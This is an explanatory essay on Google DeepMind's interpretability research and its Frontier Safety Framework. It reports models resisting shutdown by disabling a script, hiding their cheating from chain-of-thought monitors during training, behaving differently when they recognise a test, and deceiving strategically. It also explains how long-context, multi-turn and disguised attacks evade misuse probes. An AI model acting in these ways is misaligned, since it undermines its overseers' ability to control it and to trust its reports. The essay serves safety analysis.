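Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are still especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda's team largely agrees and still uses SAEs for exploration, though it stopped most of its basic research on them.

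### Starting from the problem

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's current approach. A researcher starts with a goal that matters for AGI safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they think they are being tested. The researcher then finds a proxy task, which is a measurable version of the problem in an existing model, and tries the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the chain of thought. Researchers develop new methods only if those fail. The team also welcomes more open-ended exploration, but tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

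Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests but had also become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour reappeared in roughly 8% of cases. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the subtraction might have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubted that it had.

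The approach depends heavily on choosing a good proxy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now". Such a detector could pass its benchmark but miss every carefully planned deception.

### Probes in Gemini

Google needs to notice when someone asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack, as part of the misuse safeguards that the Frontier Safety Framework requires. A second language model could read every prompt, but this might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, started with the simplest kind:

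score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at a middle layer, and w is a list of learned weights. The system flags the prompt if its average score is above a threshold.

Averaging across tokens dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt. The long test prompts consisted mostly of ordinary computer code, with such a request somewhere in them, and could run to about a million tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request contributes one nine-thousandth of the average. The simple probe missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%, because the many irrelevant tokens together outweighed the few that mattered.

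Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Taking the score of the single most suspicious token catches nearly every attack, but in a million tokens of innocent code something will usually look bad. One probe of this type wrongly flagged almost 8% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected looks for a suspicious passage:

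score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

The value vⱼ measures how harmful token j appears, and αⱼ determines its weight. The probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The team also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and improve programs, and found one that did about as well.

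| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
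| AlphaEvolve's probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error, which also includes tests not shown here, counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and a detector that keeps interrupting programmers would be useless. By that measure, the selected probe comes close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

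The results in the other columns are worse. In a multi-turn attack, the user begins innocently and becomes openly malicious over several messages. The selected probe missed a quarter of these attacks, even though its training included similar conversations. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and the probe missed more than two in five. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google now uses probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini. They catch casual misuse with little compute, but Google needs other safeguards against more persistent attackers.

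These probes also show how far the team has moved from its original aim. They detect harmful intent without explaining how Gemini represents it.

### Was Gemini trying to stay switched on?

Model forensics, another result of the new approach, means investigating whether a model's suspicious behaviour came from bad intentions or a more innocent cause. In the case Nanda and colleagues describe, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down", which looked like self-preservation.

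The researchers began by reading the model's chain of thought. It suggested that Gemini was trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, they removed the conflict by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then complied every time. They had planned to examine the model's internals next but decided that they no longer needed to.

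The experiment is good evidence that the conflict caused the behaviour in this setting. It can't rule out a weak preference for staying on that a clear order overrides, since that would produce the same result. The explanation also doesn't cover every model. When the research group Palisade repeated the test with the clearer instruction, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown. Nanda and colleagues guessed that models trained heavily on coding might treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but could not look inside those models to check.

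The method also depends on a readable chain of thought, and models are becoming harder to monitor that way. Shah and Farquhar now describe preparing for models without a readable chain of thought as a key goal of the interpretability work. For those models, researchers would have to replace the simplest method with more difficult ones that examine the model's internals.

### Whether to keep trying for full understanding

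In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to provide the robust guarantees some people want. His team's reasons go beyond SAEs. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the first part did. Modern agents also act over many steps and use outside tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction. The team also thinks powerful AI could arrive within two to five years, so it values work that produces useful results soon.

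The change drew both praise and objections. One commenter on the Alignment Forum thought that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats a simple baseline, they will keep whatever work scores well, whether or not it produced any understanding.

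Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. They want part of the field to continue with it, though they report disagreement within the team about how much. They also say they cannot rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with enough time. But they think the next researcher to join the field will usually do more good by working on a concrete safety problem. This is hard to test because there is no record of the breakthroughs that researchers missed by not pursuing them.

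Some people are still working towards reading a network the way one reads a computer program, including Turner, Wu and Batson, though their work in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) is so far on a model with a single layer. The most prominent challenge came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to cats and cars, for example, was apparently detecting a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an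 activation to include.

Others soon found supporting evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, reported that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron responds to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

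If these findings hold up, they weaken one of the team's reasons for pessimism, because it considered superposition a major obstacle. They also add another reason for the team's move away from SAEs, which researchers built to address superposition, a problem that may be much less severe than they thought.

But understanding most of the neurons individually is a long way from understanding the network. Tigges and colleagues found that one model's predictions barely changed when they kept only the most active 8% or so of its neurons for each token. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A person would have to follow how all of these neurons work together, and Cammarata agrees that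 it is an open question how much the combinations matter. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Nanda found Cammarata's work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

By the team's standard, the usefulness of neurons is the more relevant evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had in the team's own test. But they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. None of this required extra training, which makes neurons the sort of low-effort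 tool Nanda's team says it wants to try first.

Ten days later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction. The team had long aimed to fully understand neural networks, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, alongside some basic science. One of Lindsey's reasons was that more of models' reasoning now happens outside the text they produce.

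## The Frontier Safety Framework and who applies it

ASAT's tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and its probes can catch some misuse, but Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework to decide whether to release the model. This public document sets out which abilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds one.

### Four versions in two years

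Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It introduced Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0, from February 2025, recommended a level of security for each CCL and included an exploratory approach to models that might deceive their developers.

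Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. It added a CCL for manipulating people on a large scale, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. It also extended safety case reviews, which Google had carried out only before outside launches, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, and it was the latest version Google DeepMind listed in July. Its main addition is the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. In the table, "uplift" means help beyond what a person could get without generative AI.

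| Area | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Uplift TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | No fixed level |
| CBRN weapons | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Give the same people enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
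| Cyberattacks | Uplift level 1 (CCL) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory CCL) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control | No fixed level |
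| AI research | Acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research | Automation level 1 (CCL) | Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4, across the whole industry |

The security levels follow a scale that RAND, an American research institute, developed for protecting model weights from theft. Google added level 2+, which supplements RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including background checks and a security team on call around the clock. At level 3, Google would also prevent any one person from accessing the weights on their own.

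Google gives reasons for not setting a higher security level for misuse risks. The people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon are probably unable to steal it from Google. States might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders can automate their work too, and tighter security slows down research. The argument about biological weapons seems incomplete, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them.

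### Taking a model through the five steps

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an assessment under version 3.0 of the framework. Most of the steps in the assessment were already in place by then. The cyberattack tests are an example of how they work.

The first step is to identify risks. For cyberattacks, staff studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. They divided each attack into seven phases, asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost the attacker, and estimated how much of it AI could automate.

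The second step, inherent risk assessment, is to find out what the model could do without safeguards. Google tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for an updated version only if the model has improved materially in a way that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google also sets alert thresholds somewhat below the CCLs so that a model doesn't reach a CCL unnoticed between assessments.

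Gemini 3 Pro attempted 12 hard challenges, each covering a skill that professional attackers need, such as developing specialised software or staying hidden. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counted as solving it. It solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6.

Google had expected this test to become too easy for models, so it had prepared 13 more realistic challenges in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google's experts concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but had more trouble with hard ones.

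The verdict seems reasonable for that model, but it relied heavily on preliminary results from the newer test. An all-or-nothing score also gives little warning, since a model that gets through most of an attack scores the same as one that fails at the start. Google defines the CCL by expected harm, so the experts have to judge what a given test score implies about real-world harm.

In the next stage, risk mitigation, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the CCL distant, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google kept its cyber safeguards as a precaution.

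In the fourth step, residual risk assessment, staff estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. They consider how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

The last step is risk acceptance, which a model below every threshold passes automatically. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Only the security requirement applies while Google is developing a model, so a shortage of other safeguards can delay a release without stopping training.

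### A stronger model below the threshold

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did better than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on another, which covers problems in virology laboratories. It still did not reach the alert threshold, because version 3.0 of the framework had changed what the threshold measured.

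Google says it now estimates the extra harm a model might cause in the real world, where it previously looked mainly at capability. There is a good case for this change, because experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time finding public information, and outside testers found that people with less technical training gained little and were sometimes worse off. But real-world harm is much harder to measure than performance on a test, and Google calls its own estimates highly uncertain. The change also makes it harder to follow trends from one model to the next. Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro despite the limited help it gave in these tests.

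The manipulation tests involved 610 people. Some discussed an issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed people's views or behaviour more than the flashcards did. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not measurably better at changing minds.

### Stealth and situational awareness

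Google DeepMind researchers argued in 2025 that, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most capable people. They designed situational-awareness tests to measure whether a model can work out relevant facts about the system it is running in and use them to reach a goal, and stealth tests to measure whether it can pursue a forbidden aim without raising suspicion.

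They used the results to make a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an inability case in the 2025 plan's terms. Outside reviewers later used it to test a method for checking such arguments. They described four routes to harm in detail, searched for evidence against the underlying theory and developed the three most promising counter-arguments. Independent criticism is valuable because the case depends on the tests covering the abilities a model would need to cause harm and on the model trying to pass them, and a developer could easily be wrong about either.

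Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of the 11 situational-awareness tests and 1 of the 4 stealth tests. Google judged these results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though the new model did better on some tests and much worse on one stealth test. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in some limited circumstances. Google's experts replied that severe harm was still very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

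Version 3.1 changed the status of these tests. Version 3.0 had two exploratory CCLs for this kind of ability. The new stealth and situational awareness TCL has almost the same wording as the first of these, so Google has moved the threshold from the category for severe harm to the one for significant harm, which does not require a safety case. But the threshold now has explicit rules for accepting the risk, and a model that reaches it must undergo periodic assessments that take internal use into account.

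The second of the old CCLs covered models that might undermine human control even when people monitored their outputs, including their written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent. This omission is surprising because models are becoming harder to monitor, although the general assessment of remaining risk could still cover such models.

### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that it went first to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. The staged release gave defenders a head start and follows the 2025 plan's idea of restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users.

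Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. Independent testers examined the model for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. In the CBRN section, Google also considers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which would undermine any argument that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The safeguards include safety training, protections during use, action against abusive accounts and AI control. Google also tested its defences against jailbreaks for cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm.

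Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. The lack of significant acceleration suggests that Argon had not reached the acceleration CCL, which depends on whether AI progress has actually sped up. Google can measure its own progress, which gives it better evidence than any benchmark could. But outsiders cannot easily check that evidence, and the CCL is reached only after progress has already sped up.

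As a warning about monitoring, the report also describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, in which the chain of thought affected the model's reward (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Among the cases where the model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the chain of thought, that share stayed about the same. Version 3.1 gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard for high-risk internal use, so Google could weaken one of its own safeguards by training in this way. Google had said that it calculated most rewards for Gemini 3 Pro without reference to the model's reasoning.

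On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities and a greater capacity for long tasks. Gemini models had already been meeting an alert threshold for cyberattacks since 2.5 Pro. Under version 3.1 of the framework, such gains in ability could undermine an earlier argument that the risk was acceptable, so Google could hardly justify releasing Carbon on Argon's results alone.

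### Who approves a release

When it published its 2025 plan, Google DeepMind described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the responsibility work. The AGI Safety Council, under Shane Legg, analysed the risks of AGI and recommended safety measures.

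Version 2.0 of the Framework listed both councils, along with Google's Trust and Compliance Council, as examples of the bodies that would approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the Framework.

Version 3.1 names none of them. Outside releases and high-risk internal uses need approval from "the appropriate governance function". A short governance section adds that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. The councils may well still do the same work, and a company-wide document could have good reasons not to name bodies that belong to one laboratory. But an outsider can no longer tell from the Framework who makes the decision, or whether the leadership changes and the responsibility team's move in August 2026 affected it.

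A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made a similar criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The researcher asked who could block a release and what would happen if internal teams disagreed. The Framework also allows Google to bring in outside experts "as needed", but doesn't specify when Google would do so or what the experts would see. Anthropic, by comparison, has promised outside reviews of its risk reports under certain conditions.

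The researcher also objected that two of the new thresholds are vague. The TCL and the CCL for CBRN weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain how to distinguish the two. Nor does it specify which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL. Overall, the researcher considered 3.1 an improvement, mainly because of the earlier thresholds and stronger security. The researcher also welcomed Google's apparent decision to keep one framework, when Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate ones to comply with Californian and European law.

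### What Google has committed itself to

When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider what rival models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google argues that releasing a model adds little risk if a similarly capable one is already public with few safeguards. By the same reasoning, Google may fall short of its recommended security level if it at least matches the protection of comparable models.

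The argument is sound for a single release, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. If every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard, and each company could use the others as an excuse. The rule also gives Google less reason to strengthen its safeguards just when a competitor has released something dangerous. But Google treats rival models as only one of several factors, and it doesn't list them as a factor in its safeguards against misalignment. The omission makes sense, because a badly protected model elsewhere doesn't make a misaligned model inside Google safer.

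Google also states that some of its measures will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. It makes this point most strongly about level 4 security, which it recommends for models that can automate AI research but says the whole field must adopt. This level of security would greatly hinder research, and a company that adopted it alone might fall behind without making the world much safer. This reliance on other companies also means that Google's commitment is weakest for the models it considers most dangerous. Google's description of the problem is fair, and it matches the 2025 plan's view that technical work needs governance alongside it.

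Such details matter more as governments begin to rely on these frameworks, because a company can comply fully with one that leaves most decisions to its own judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold developers to account.

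### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a six-page summary, called a model card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist, called its information about safety tests "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson also said that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version of the model was generally available. Google published that report later in the year.

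In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul summit, Time magazine reported. The company replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google treated the March version as a preview, but people were already using it, and any risk begins with use. The delay also mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the first two Google models to meet the alert threshold for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Google published a detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro, its next major model that year. But version 3.1 of the Framework still does not require Google to publish an assessment before releasing a model. If a model that has reached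 a CCL poses a serious risk to the public that Google has not dealt with, the company only "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities.
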